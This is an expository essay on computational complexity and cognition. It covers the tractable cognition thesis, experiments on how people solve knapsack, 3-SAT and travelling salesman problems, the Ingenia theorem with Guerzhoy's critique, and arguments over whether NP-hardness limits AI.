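Tsotsos inferred that the work must grow exponentially with the number of pixels. Paul Kube replied in 1990 that it need not, because the suitcase shortcut also works here. The number of steps is roughly the square of the number of pixels multiplied by the highest brightness value. For a 100-by-100 image with brightness up to 255, that is about 2.6 × 10¹⁰ steps, or less than half a minute at a billion steps a second, even though the image has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of pixels. The problem is NP-hard only because the model allows brightness values with any number of digits, which no eye or camera produces. Kube's objection does not affect Tsotsos's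 suggestion that the visual system uses knowledge of the target to narrow the search.

The language results also depend on what counts as input. Edward Barton, Robert Berwick and Eric Ristad showed in 1987 that recognising grammatical sentences is NP-hard for grammars that combine ambiguous words with agreement. "Sheep" can be singular or plural, and "fish" can be a noun or a verb. Agreement requires the reading of one word to fit the readings of others, much as a variable in 3-SAT must keep the same value in every clause.

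The proof treats the grammar and dictionary as part of the input, so it applies to a machine that must handle every grammar of this kind. An English speaker mostly uses one grammar, and for any fixed grammar of this kind, recognition takes polynomial time, although the constant factor may be enormous.

Understanding a sentence can be hard even when its grammar is simple. Szymanik and Verbrugge (2018) note in *Tractability and the computational mind* that the meanings of some natural-language constructions are essentially NP-complete to evaluate. For example, verifying a strict reading of "Most of the guests know each other" at a party of 100 requires finding 51 guests who all know one another, and the general version of that problem is NP-complete. Most listeners would probably accept the sentence on a looser reading, or on a general impression of the room.

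### The tractable cognition thesis

People plan, diagnose, see and talk, often within seconds. If P and NP differ, then either brains can do something that ordinary computers cannot do efficiently, or the NP-hard models do not describe exactly what people do. Supporters of the tractable cognition thesis choose the second explanation, holding that minds compute only tractable functions because brains have limited time and hardware. Bylander's planning paper opens with a similar claim, that no intelligent creature has time for intractable computations.

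An NP-hard model can still have value under the thesis. Van Rooij (2015), in *How the curse of intractability can be cognitive science's blessing*, argues that such a model may overgeneralise, giving the right output for every input that people can handle but also covering inputs that they cannot. The STRIPS model, for example, covers both making breakfast and the 30-disc Tower of Hanoi. The remedy is to look for a restricted version that is tractable and still covers the inputs people can handle. Van Rooij, Evans and colleagues, in *Identifying Sources of Intractability in Cognitive Models*, apply this strategy to a model of how people draw analogies.

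Switching to a different kind of model is less promising. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued in the 1990s that psychologists should abandon logical models of everyday reasoning, because checking a set of beliefs for consistency is NP-hard. They preferred Bayesian models, but Bayesian inference is NP-hard too. Van Rooij finds intractability in every framework general enough to be interesting, including neural networks and dynamical systems.

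Hard instances may be rare. Bylander reports that, under certain assumptions about how instances arise, most STRIPS problems are easy. Van Rooij argues in *Tractable Cognition* that if hard instances never occur, the real task is a restricted problem, and theorists should analyse that problem instead. This is a reasonable demand on a psychological theory, but an agent loses little by failing on instances it almost never meets, even if no one can say exactly which instances those are.

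### Polynomial time or a small parameter

The thesis needs a definition of "tractable". Marcello Frixione proposed polynomial time in 2001, and van Rooij calls the resulting claim the P-Cognition thesis. Van Rooij considers it too strict and proposes the FPT-Cognition thesis, which requires only fixed-parameter tractability. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if an algorithm can solve every instance in time f(k) × nᶜ, where n is the input size, c is a constant and k is a parameter, some feature of the instance such as the number of exceptions to a rule. f may grow very quickly, but it depends only on k, so large inputs are manageable as long as k is small.

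Van Rooij's main example is an NP-complete problem called vertex cover. The input is a network of nodes and connections, and the task is to choose at most k nodes so that every connection has a chosen node on at least one end. Suppose a host has 1,000 possible guests and a list of pairs who cannot be in the same room, and is willing to leave out at most ten people. The guests are the nodes, the listed pairs are the connections, and the people left out are the chosen nodes.

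There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sets of guests, or about 10³⁰¹. Even testing only the sets of ten, at 10,000 sets a second, would take about 800 billion years. But the host can start with any feuding pair, since one of the two must be excluded. The host tries excluding the first person and moves on to a remaining feud, returning to try the second person if that fails. Each choice uses up one of the ten exclusions, so there are at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, sequences of choices. At about 1,000 steps each, that is roughly a million steps, which would take less than two minutes at van Rooij's assumed speed of 10,000 steps a second.

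The host can also shrink the problem first. Anyone with more than ten feuds must be excluded, because keeping that person would mean excluding more than ten enemies. Each remaining guest then has at most ten feuds, so ten exclusions can end at most 100. If more than 100 feuds are left, there is no solution. Every fixed-parameter tractable problem can be similarly reduced to a core whose size depends only on the parameter. In *A Note on Tractability and Artificial Intelligence*, Besold and Robere (2013) liken this to the way people simplify a problem before solving it. They propose extending van Rooij's requirement to AI as a "Tractable AGI thesis", under which models of cognitive capacities would have to be fixed-parameter tractable for parameters that are small in practice.

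How small the parameter must be depends on the algorithm. The simple method takes 29 hours with 20 exclusions and more than three million years with 50. Better algorithms replace 2ᵏ with about 1.28ᵏ, so 50 exclusions take a few hundred thousand steps.

A small parameter does not seem to help with some problems. If the host instead wants ten guests who together know everyone else, the problem is dominating set, which theorists believe is not fixed-parameter tractable when the parameter is the number of guests chosen. They believe the same of STRIPS planning in general when the parameter is the length of the plan, although some further restrictions on the actions make it tractable. So the fact that people rarely plan many steps ahead is not enough to explain how they plan.

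The two versions of the thesis rule out different theories. A theory on which people solve vertex cover fails the polynomial-time test, but passes van Rooij's test if the cover is small in the situations that the theory describes. However, every problem in NP is fixed-parameter tractable for some parameter, even if that parameter is just the size of the whole input. Van Rooij's version therefore places little constraint on theories of a particular ability until somebody identifies the parameters and measures them in real situations. For the travelling salesman problem, Szymanik and Verbrugge give a plausible candidate, the number of cities that lie inside a circle formed by the others. If all the cities lie on the circle, the best tour follows it, and the problem remains manageable when only a few lie inside.

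Pantsar (2020), in *Descriptive Complexity, Computational Tractability, and the Logical and Cognitive Foundations of Mathematics*, doubts that either test should be a strict limit, but would keep the complexity classes as rough guidelines. People solve problems of bounded size, and they often use diagrams or other methods that the optimal algorithm does not use. Szymanik and Verbrugge defend the idealisation that input size is unbounded because there is no natural limit on, for example, the length of a sentence. Both points seem right, so a hardness proof is best treated as a reason to examine how a model would perform on realistic inputs.

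If minds are tractable in either sense, human-level AI needs to be competent only on the restricted versions of the general models that people handle, and does not have to solve the general models in the worst case. Experiments on people can help identify those restricted versions.

### Can an agent just approximate?

Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2012), in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, argue that psychologists cannot defend an intractable model by saying that nobody solves these problems exactly, so the exact versions hardly matter. If people use a rule of thumb that does not compute what the model describes, then the model is wrong about what they compute and should be revised. This argument matters for explaining the mind, but not much for building an agent, because an engineer whose robot plans well enough doesn't need to know which function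 it computes.

A more serious difficulty is that approximation can also be NP-hard. Dagum and Luby (1993) proved this for inference in *Approximating probabilistic inference in Bayesian belief networks is NP-hard*. To see why, suppose a fast method could estimate any probability in a network to within 0.4. We could convert a formula into a network as before, enter as an observation that the formula is true, and use the method to estimate the probability that variable A is true.

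If the estimate is 0.5 or more, the real probability is at least 0.1, so a formula that has any solution has one with A true. If the estimate is below 0.5, the real probability is below 0.9, so such a formula likewise has a solution with A false. A solver can fix A to that value, add it to the observations, and repeat the process for each remaining variable. It then checks whether the full assignment satisfies the formula. This takes one crude estimate per variable, so a formula with 500 variables would need 500 estimates.

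Randomized algorithms do not avoid the problem unless they can solve every problem in NP efficiently, which few theorists believe. Besold and Robere cite a similar result for finding the most probable explanation, and Ashraf Abdelbar proved another in 2004 for a form of abduction in which each hypothesis has a cost.

These results rule out a guarantee of accuracy on every network, but some networks and some questions are easier. The networks in the proofs behave like logical formulas because some of their probabilities are zero or one. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) describes a later algorithm by Dagum and Luby that gives good estimates in polynomial time when no probabilities are extreme, at least if the number of observations is limited. Huggins concludes that determinism makes the problem hard. Difficulty also depends on the question being asked. With no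 observations to take into account, a program can simulate the network 10,000 times and count how often an event occurs, which usually gives its probability to within 0.01.

Other tasks are easier to approximate. Polynomial-time algorithms can pack a suitcase to within one per cent of the best possible value, and the blocks-world method never produces a plan more than twice as long as the shortest one. An agent also doesn't always need an accurate probability. A doctor choosing between two treatments only needs to know which is better, and if they are nearly equal, choosing the worse one does little harm.

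Some psychologists attribute people's useful shortcuts to evolution, which they think equipped us with simple rules suited to our environment, specialised mental modules, or ways of making the best use of limited computing power. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, argue that all three proposals only move the intractability to evolution, which would have to find the right rules or modules. Some researchers make a related argument about finding human-like AI by machine learning. The evolutionary objection is strong against the claim that evolution found the best possible shortcuts, but weaker against the claim that it found serviceable ones, unless finding those is also intractable under the conditions in which our ancestors evolved.

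## How well do people solve NP-complete problems?

Definitions of general AI usually take human ability as the standard, so it matters how well people solve NP-complete problems. Psychologists and economists have tested people on small instances, mostly of the knapsack problem, the travelling salesman problem and 3-SAT. People often miss the best answer even with only ten items to choose from, but their answers are usually close to it. They can draw a good route on a map in under a minute.

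### A knapsack that defeats the obvious method

The obvious way to pack a knapsack is the greedy method, which ranks the items by value per unit of weight, then goes down the list and takes each item that still fits. *Uncertainty and computational complexity* (Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski, 2018) gives an instance with ten items and a weight limit of 265. Here are the items in greedy order.

| Item | Value | Weight | Value per unit of weight |
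|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 21 | 1.48 |
| 2 | 141 | 97 | 1.45 |
| 3 | 46 | 32 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 30 | 21 | 1.43 |
| 5 | 74 | 52 | 1.42 |
| 6 | 105 | 75 | 1.40 |
| 7 | 119 | 86 | 1.38 |
| 8 | 160 | 116 | 1.38 |
| 9 | 59 | 43 | 1.37 |
| 10 | 71 | 54 | 1.31 |

The greedy method takes items 1 to 5, which weigh 223 and are worth 322. That leaves room for 42, and the lightest remaining item weighs 43. The best choice is items 2, 5 and 8, which weigh exactly 265 and are worth 375. Removing items 1, 3 and 4 frees 74, which with the unused 42 makes room for item 8, which weighs 116. The three removed items are worth 107, while item 8 is worth 160.

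An algorithm by Sartaj Sahni improves on the greedy method by adding some exhaustive search. It tries every set of k items as a starting point, fills the remaining space greedily, and keeps the best result. The Sahni-k of an instance is the smallest k at which the algorithm finds the best set.

With k = 0 the algorithm is the greedy method, and it reaches 322. With k = 1 it tries ten starting points, and the best of them, item 7, leads to 367. With k = 2 it can start from items 2 and 8, which leave exactly enough room for item 5, but it takes items 1 and 4 instead because they rank higher, and it ends with 362. Starting from items 2 and 5 gives 322, starting from 5 and 8 gives 341, and every other pair includes an item outside the best set (2, 5 and 8). The instance therefore has a Sahni-k of 3, and the algorithm has to try 120 sets of three items to be sure of solving it.

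### How people pack

Murawski and Bossaerts (2016), in *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, gave 20 people eight instances of the knapsack problem, each with 10 to 12 items. Each person had two attempts at each instance and up to four minutes per attempt. Participants clicked items to add them to the knapsack or remove them, while the screen showed the total value and weight.

Participants found the best set in 37.4 per cent of attempts, compared with about 10 per cent expected from trying sets at random. Individual success rates ranged from 6 to 56 per cent. Success fell as Sahni-k rose, from roughly three-quarters of attempts at k = 0 to about 7 per cent at k = 4. An earlier experiment with 124 people and the same instances also found that success fell as Sahni-k rose. But with only eight instances, it is hard to separate the effect of Sahni-k from other sources of difficulty, such as values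 and weights so closely correlated that the items are hard to rank.

People did much better at finding a good-enough solution than at finding the best one. The average submission was worth 97.4 per cent of the best possible value, compared with 85.3 per cent for a knapsack filled at random. People came closest to the best value on the instances where they found the best packing least often. Those instances may have many packings of nearly equal value, which would make it easy to find a good one but hard to pick out the best.

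Murawski and Bossaerts paid participants according to the value they packed, with no bonus for the best set, so 37.4 per cent may understate how often people could find it if exactness were rewarded. Participants also could not tell when they had succeeded, since a total of 375 does not rule out 376. Of those who found the best set on their first attempt, 31.2 per cent missed it on their second. Murawski and Bossaerts take this to mean that most did not realise they had found it. That is plausible but a little strong, since more than two-thirds found it again.

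People tended to start greedily and then look for improvements, but they rarely removed items they had added early. Their first full knapsack therefore strongly affected how close they came to the best set. In the instance above, someone who started with items 1, 3 and 4 would have to remove all three to reach the best set. Participants who swapped several items at once, which presumably takes more working memory, did better on instances with a high Sahni-k.

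The 20 participants also tried different packings. Each examined 3.6 per cent of the possible packings on average, but together they examined 42.1 per cent, and on every instance at least one of them found the best set quickly. Yampolskiy's two human oracles would therefore perform very differently here. HumanBest could solve all eight instances, because choosing the best of 20 packings only requires comparing their totals, whereas the typical participant solved about three.

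### Measuring hardness across problems

Sahni-k applies only to knapsacks. In *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance*, Franco, Doroc and colleagues (2022) wanted measures that would work for any NP-complete problem. They recruited 24 people for 3-SAT and 23 for the travelling salesman problem, and compared the results with earlier data on knapsacks. All the questions had yes/no answers. In the 3-SAT task, each clause was a light bulb that lit up when the participant's switch settings satisfied it.

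| Problem | Instance size | Time limit | Mean accuracy | Individual range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT | 5 variables | 110 seconds | 87% | 75–98% |
| Travelling salesman | 20 cities | 40 seconds | 85% | 76–93% |
| Knapsack | 6 items | 25 seconds | 83% | 56–90% |

The problem sizes are more informative than the accuracies because Franco and colleagues used pilot tests to choose moderately difficult formulas and maps, aiming for about 85 per cent accuracy on 3-SAT. People reached that accuracy on formulas with only five variables.

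The study used three measures of hardness. The simplest is how close an instance is to the point at which half of all random instances have a solution, which is also where instances are hardest for algorithms. For five-variable formulas, this point was 4.8 clauses per variable, compared with 4.27 for very large formulas. The second measure is the number of solutions. The third, which Franco and colleagues call instance complexity, is the gap between the target and the best attainable result, scaled to allow comparison. For a knapsack, it is the difference between the target value and the best attainable value, divided by the total value of all the items.

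The ten items above are worth 836 in total, and the best set is worth 375. If the question is whether some set is worth at least 370, the gap between the target and the best value is 5/836, or 0.6 per cent of the total. With a target of 300, the gap is 9 per cent, which should make the question easier because many more sets reach the target.

On all three problems, people were less accurate near the tipping point, when there were few solutions, and when the gap was small. On 3-SAT and the travelling salesman problem, where they could stop early, they spent longer on instances near the tipping point and still got more of them wrong. The gap explained 74 per cent of the variation in accuracy between instances for the travelling salesman problem and 47 per cent for the knapsack problem, but only 17 per cent for 3-SAT. The 3-SAT figure is probably low because all the clauses in a solvable formula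 can be true at once, so its gap is always zero and cannot be used to distinguish easy solvable formulas from hard ones.

So the features that make an instance slow for computer algorithms to solve also make it harder for people, even though people use different methods and have much smaller memories. This does not show that human effort grows exponentially with problem size, because the instances of each problem were all the same size.

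*The neural dynamics associated with computational complexity* (Franco, Bossaerts and Murawski, 2024) then tested 20 people in a brain scanner on 56 of the six-item knapsack questions. Participants saw the items for three seconds, then had 22 seconds to work out the answer in their heads. Mean accuracy was 78 per cent, and scores ranged from 48 per cent, about what guessing would give, to 95 per cent. People again did worse near the tipping point. Late in the solving period, harder instances produced more activity in several brain regions that respond to many kinds of demanding tasks. Tests of memory and other basic abilities were only weakly related to knapsack performance.

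The 78 per cent score is less impressive than it looks. In half of the questions, the answer was yes with a target of at most 40 per cent of the items' total value, or no with a target of at least 85 per cent. A participant could get all of these right by comparing the target with the total. If they guessed on the other half, they would average 75 per cent overall without packing anything. Participants may not have done this, and people in the 2022 experiments clicked more on harder instances, which suggests that they were searching for a solution. Still, a correct "yes" is much weaker evidence that someone solved the problem exactly than a packed knapsack is.

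### Drawing short tours

People seem to do much better when the problem is a map. *A model of human performance on the travelling salesperson problem* (MacGregor, Ormerod and Chronicle, 2000) describes two experiments from 1996 in which 45 people drew tours of ten points and 20 people drew tours of twenty, with at most five minutes per map. On average, their tours were 3.8 per cent longer than the shortest possible tour at ten points and 6.3 per cent longer at twenty. Always going to the nearest unvisited point gave tours 6.0 and 11.5 per cent longer than the shortest. A map of twenty points has about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible tours, so nobody can have compared more than a tiny fraction of them.

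People can also attempt much larger instances on maps. For *Human Performance on Visually Presented Traveling Salesperson Problems* (2006), Dry, Lee and colleagues gave 40 people maps of 10 to 120 points with no time limit. The tours became less accurate as the maps grew, but beyond 70 points they levelled off at about 11 per cent longer than the estimated shortest tour. The time people took grew almost in proportion to the number of points, at about 1.7 seconds per point plus six seconds. A 120-point map, which has about 3 × 10¹⁹⁶ possible tours, took around three and a half minutes, including drawing the lines.

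Geometry is part of the explanation. On a flat map, the shortest tour never crosses itself, and it visits the points on the outer boundary in the order a rubber band stretched around them would touch them. People can see the outline and the crossings. Of 455 tours that people drew in the 1996 experiments, only 11 had crossing lines, and 449 followed the boundary in order. People still have to decide where to fit in the interior points. MacGregor and colleagues built a model that draws the outline, picks a starting point and a direction, and adds each interior point where the detour is smallest. Its tours were close in length to people's.

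The 1996 experiments also found that difficulty depended on the number of interior points rather than the total number. This fits Szymanik and Verbrugge's suggestion that the problem remains manageable when few cities lie inside the boundary. But the maps may have exaggerated the effect. Ormerod and Chronicle (1999), in *Global perceptual processing in problem solving*, point out that the ten-point maps were made by moving one to five dots inwards from a circle, so the maps with fewer interior points also looked more like circles. When they asked 24 students to rate drawn tours simply as figures, the shorter tours got better ratings. People may therefore find a short tour partly by drawing the shape that looks best.

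People may also divide the map into groups of points. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Human Cognition for Solving the Travelling Salesperson Problem* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants grouped the points on a map and drew a tour of them. On 52 per cent of trials, the tour followed the person's own grouping perfectly. Someone could follow a grouping and still use the outline, for instance to decide the order of the groups.

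Sajedinia, Pizlo and Hélie (2019), in *Investigating the role of the visual system*, tested whether the layout of the cities helps people find short tours. They divided 91 students into three groups and gave each student 30 maps of 50 cities. The first group's tours were measured by distance on the screen and were on average 12.6 per cent longer than the best. The second group saw half the cities in red and half in blue, and travel between colours counted as twice the distance on the screen. With those distances doubled, their tours were on average 20.7 per cent longer than the best. The third group saw the same colours without the doubling and did as well as the first, so the colours alone were not a distraction.

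The extra cost meant that a route that looked short could be expensive. It also gave people one more rule to keep in mind, which may account for some of the difference. Similarly, a 1974 study by Polivanova, which Ormerod and Chronicle cite, found that people given problems with 4 to 10 points found better tours when they saw the points drawn than when they had a table of the distances. The problem was the same in both forms, but people could not see the outline in the table.

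### What people can and cannot solve

People clearly achieve good-enough solving on small knapsacks, and on maps with as many as 120 points if a tour 11 per cent too long is acceptable. The 3-SAT experiment did not test this, since a yes/no answer cannot be nearly right. People also achieve limited exact solving, though unreliably, on instances that a computer can solve in a fraction of a second. Nothing in these experiments suggests that they achieve worst-case solving. The nearly constant time per point on maps is the time people need to draw a fairly short tour, not to find the shortest one, so it is not evidence of worst-case solving.

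These results come from volunteers, mostly students and other young adults, who worked for a short time on an unfamiliar task, so they are weak evidence of what a trained person could do. For example, the table method for packing a suitcase needs 10 × 265, or 2,650, entries for the ten-item knapsack. Someone who had learned the method and filled in an entry every five seconds would have the exact answer in under four hours, using only pencil and paper. The participants who failed within four minutes lacked a method and enough time and memory, all of which a person can acquire. Murawski and Bossaerts suggest that such a table could reduce the load on working memory.

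Practice might also help, although the evidence is limited. In the 2022 experiments, people became faster but no more accurate at 3-SAT and the travelling salesman problem during a session of nearly two hours. Acuña and Parada (2010) came closer to real planning conditions in *People Efficiently Explore the Solution Space*, where they told 28 people the length of their tours and let them keep trying. They describe the results as near-optimal. None of these experiments tested professional dispatchers or schedulers, who may spend years on one kind of instance.

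In most of the on-screen experiments, the computer also did some of the work for people by adding up weights, measuring routes or lighting the bulbs for satisfied clauses. More help can change the results completely. MacGregor and colleagues cite a 1971 study in which people working with a computer produced tours at least as short as the computer's own, and often shorter. Computers now need less human help. Sajedinia and colleagues used Concorde, a free solver that finds exact solutions, to find the best tours of their 50-city maps. A student with the same program could have matched its results on the ordinary maps.

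## Does the hardness of NP-complete problems rule out or limit general AI?

No person or known program can solve large enough instances of an NP-complete problem. Some writers have concluded that this hardness is an obstacle to general AI. One argument is that training a machine to behave like a person is itself intractable, so nobody will manage it. Another is that AI can never have much of an advantage over people, because the problems worth solving become harder much faster than a machine can become smarter. Both arguments rely on results about the worst cases, so their strength largely depends on whether AI systems and the people who build them face those cases. In October 2026, AI models refuted one of the main hypotheses about how hard those cases are.

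### A theorem about learning from human behaviour

Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues made the argument about training in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has a perfect source of examples of human behaviour and may use any learning method. Ingenia's task is the AI-by-Learning problem. The input is a number K and a way of drawing examples from a distribution D, where each example pairs a situation with something a person did in it. Ingenia must find a program A, no longer than K, that satisfies

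Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

for situations s drawn from the distribution. B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of behaviours that would be suitable in situation s, and n is the size of the situation's description. The fraction |B_s| / |B| is the success rate of choosing at random. If ten out of 1,000 possible replies would be suitable, a random choice succeeds one per cent of the time, and the program has to beat that by a margin ε(n). The margin may shrink as situations get larger, but no faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. The learning method may also fail most of the time, as long as its chance of success obeys the same limit.

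Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no efficient method can meet even these very low demands. They call this result the Ingenia theorem.

The proof is a reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Its input is a number k and a source of pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit. One of two things is guaranteed to be true:

1. Some efficient program of size at most k predicts y from x every time.
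2. No program of size at most k predicts y noticeably better than a coin flip.

The task is to tell which. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this is NP-hard, in a sense that allows randomised reductions.

Suppose that Ingenia has a fast method for AI-by-Learning. We can treat each x as a situation and each y as the behaviour that a person showed in it, and set K equal to k. With only two possible behaviours, a random choice is right half the time. If a perfect short program exists, the method has some chance of returning a program that beats a coin flip, and if no short program beats a coin flip, the method cannot return one that does. We can therefore tell these two cases apart by running the method many times and testing each program it returns on fresh examples. For instance, if one run in 100 succeeds and the resulting program beats a coin flip by one percentage point, 500 runs with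 a million test examples each would give the right answer more than 99 per cent of the time. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would thus solve an NP-hard problem.

Prediction can be this hard when, for example, y is one bit of an encrypted version of x. A short program that contains the key predicts y perfectly, but finding that program from examples would mean breaking the cipher. A program can therefore be easy to run but very hard to find, so the theorem is compatible with van Rooij's view that minds compute only tractable functions.

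### Guerzhoy's reply

Human behaviour may be much easier to learn than a cipher. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the proof by van Rooij and colleagues uses the letter D for two different distributions. In their definition of AI-by-Learning, D is the distribution of situations and human responses, but in the reduction it is whatever distribution the Perfect-vs-Chance instance supplies. A method that learns well from human behaviour might fail on encrypted bits, and then it would not help solve Perfect-vs-Chance.

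The appendix to the 2024 paper closes this gap by requiring the method to work "regardless of the distribution". This makes the reduction correct, but it changes the problem to learning any efficiently computable pattern from examples. Computer scientists have known since Leslie Valiant's work in the 1980s that some such patterns are probably unlearnable, and that result is not specific to people.

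Guerzhoy also shows that the proof, if it worked, would imply that feasible tasks are intractable. One could replace human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by what they show, without changing any step. The proof would then show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, although Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a successful network for it in 2012. ImageNet is finite, so, like nine-by-nine Sudoku, it is not intractable in the strict sense. But the proof would also apply to Guerzhoy's other example, telling dark images from bright ones, which is easy for images of every size.

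Van Rooij and colleagues do require that a computer can draw examples from D in polynomial time, and they treat this restriction as significant. But it does not exclude ciphers, and it does not capture the great deal of structure we know human behaviour has. For example, a person's chess moves almost always follow the rules of chess.

A better defence might be that some human behaviour is like a cipher, because people can carry out algorithms, including encryption, by following instructions. Guerzhoy answers that people usually need pen and paper for this. If the examples include the written steps, learning may be much easier. If they leave out both the steps and a secret key, no learner could predict the result. But this seems a poor test of human-likeness, because a machine could use its own key to imitate a person who encrypts messages.

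A repaired proof would also have to account for inductive bias, the tendency of each learning method to find some kinds of pattern more easily than others. Engineers designed convolutional networks, the kind that Krizhevsky and colleagues used, to suit images. To show that human-like AI is out of reach, one would have to show that no efficient method has a bias that suits human behaviour. Guerzhoy compares the existing proof to calling a particular formula hard because satisfiability is NP-complete, without checking whether the formula has only two conditions per clause, which would make it easy to solve.

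Van Rooij and colleagues' result is not a lower bound on the real difficulty, although they present it as one. They argue that Ingenia works under better conditions than any real engineer, and those conditions do make the task easier in some respects. But the requirement to cope with every distribution makes it harder.

This objection seems decisive against the claim about human-like AI. If NP-hard problems have no efficient randomised algorithms, the theorem does rule out a completely general learner guaranteed to make progress whenever a short program fits the data, but people are not learners of that kind either. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human-like AI can be learned, and a theorem about human behaviour in particular may still be possible. But language models already predict the next word of human writing far better than chance, which makes it hard to believe that human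 behaviour in general resembles encrypted bits. Their success is not a formal counterexample, because the theorem concerns situations of unlimited size.

### Does hardness limit what an AI could achieve?

Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, argued in *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears* that AI could not quickly become vastly more intelligent by redesigning itself. Naam's main example was simulating molecules, which is still hard even though a dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s. Even the fastest and crudest methods take time proportional to the square of the problem's size. If designing intelligence scaled the same way, Naam wrote, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design an AI only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself.

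The 70 per cent figure comes from dividing the square root of two by two. This calculation assumes that a team of intelligence 1 can build only an AI of intelligence 1, but the example begins with such a team building an AI of intelligence 2. Naam's follow-up post uses a consistent model in which a designer of intelligence 1 can create a mind of intelligence 2, and the effort required rises with the square of the intelligence created. Successive generations then have intelligence 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36 and 3.67, approaching a ceiling of 4. If the effort rises exponentially instead, the ceiling is about 3.1.

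Both ceilings assume that computing power stays fixed. In the square-law version, which is polynomial and has nothing to do with NP-hardness, doubling computing power doubles the ceiling to 8. In the exponential version, a thousand times more computing power raises the ceiling only to about 11, so the argument would have some force if designing AI were exponentially difficult. Naam thinks it might be, because many real problems are exponentially difficult, including the travelling salesman problem. That is weak evidence, because nobody has shown that designing a better AI requires solving hard instances of such problems exactly.

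Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, similarly argued that people who can push forward the boundary of hard problems "need never fear for lack of work", because theorists have proved that some mathematical problems will always be hard or impossible for computers. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, points out that chess and Go are computationally hard in the same way, and that computers already beat people at both.

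Gwern reconstructs the general argument in eight steps, which run roughly as follows.

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent must solve are in difficult complexity classes, such as NP or NP-hard.
2. Such tasks can be solved only when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger problems than other agents can.
4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly greater reward.
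5. Slightly greater rewards have only small long-term consequences.
6. An AI that becomes the best agent will therefore have only small long-term consequences.
7. If each AI has only small consequences, so do all AIs together.
8. AI will therefore have only small long-term consequences.

#### Worst cases

Step 1 needs correcting. Being in NP does not make a task difficult, since NP contains every yes/no problem in P. Even for NP-hard tasks, step 2 holds only if the agent needs an exact answer and meets instances close to the worst case.

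Many real instances of NP-complete problems are not hard to solve. For the travelling salesman problem, Gwern notes that programs have found exact shortest tours of up to 85,900 cities. For a map of 1,904,711 cities around the world, a tour found by 2007 is within 0.0474 per cent of the best possible. In *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow recalls a famous textbook cartoon in which an employee excuses a failure to find a fast algorithm by pointing to all the experts who have also failed. Fortnow now teaches students that an NP-completeness proof is a reason to try other approaches, because good tools can often solve or approximate practical instances.

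An agent can also change the problem. A warehouse robot may be worse than a person at finding its way around, but the owner can put barcodes on the floor so that it can always read its location from them.

Worst cases are harder to avoid when somebody else picks the instances. Cipher designers try to make every message hard to read without the key, so an intelligent attacker cannot rely on finding an easy one. Breaking most ciphers in use is not known to be NP-complete, but it would be in P if P equalled NP. Hardness can limit an AI here, but only on the mathematical part of the task. Gwern gives examples of how the US National Security Agency avoids having to break ciphers mathematically, including intercepting computers in the post, stealing keys and exploiting software bugs.

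#### Speed and method

Step 3 is more plausible than Gwern allows, at least for exhaustive search. Gwern argues that faster hardware and better code can double the size of the problems an agent solves, or multiply it by ten or more. This is true when the number of steps is polynomial in the size of the input. With an algorithm that takes n³ steps, a computer a million times faster can handle inputs 100 times larger in the same time. But each extra variable in a 3-SAT formula doubles the number of assignments for an exhaustive search to check, so the same computer can handle only about 20 more variables.

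A person testing one assignment a minute would need about 128 years to try every assignment for a formula with 26 variables. In that time, a computer testing a billion a second could do the same for only about 62 variables. Good solvers can handle random formulas with 500 variables because they use better methods than exhaustive search. An AI's advantage over people on such problems would therefore have to come mostly from its methods, and hardness results set no obvious limit on how much better than ours they could be on the instances that matter.

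Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, argues similarly in a passage Gwern quotes that if P and NP are different, this limits all classical digital computers and plausibly brains too, so it "says nothing about the differences" between people and machines. He adds that to defeat humanity, robots would only need imperfect rules of thumb that were better than the ones evolution gave us, not a way to solve arbitrary NP problems in polynomial time.

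#### Small advantages

Steps 4 and 5 are not about complexity. Gwern replies that small differences on individual tasks can add up or compound into large differences in what an agent achieves. For example, a player with a 52 per cent chance of winning each round has about a 90 per cent chance of winning most of 1,001 rounds. Step 7 is questionable for a similar reason, because anyone with one useful AI can run many copies of it.

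For some tasks, though, better search does bring diminishing returns. Finding the shortest possible world tour, for example, would cut less than 0.05% from the length of the best one known. Good-enough answers are often easy to find, which weakens the claim that NP-hard tasks defeat everyone, but also means that an AI much better at searching for routes would have little left to gain. The size of an AI's overall advantage therefore depends on which tasks matter and how much better they could be done, and complexity theory does not determine either.

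### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Gwern also warned that arguments from hardness often depend on unproved conjectures, which could be wrong. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced in 1999, turned out to be wrong in October 2026. It stated that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables.

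The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP because some running times lie between polynomial and exponential. With n = 10,000 variables, for example, n³ is 10¹², 2^√n is about 10³⁰, and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹⁰. Even if P ≠ NP, 3-SAT could have an algorithm with an intermediate running time such as 2^√n, but ETH rules that out.

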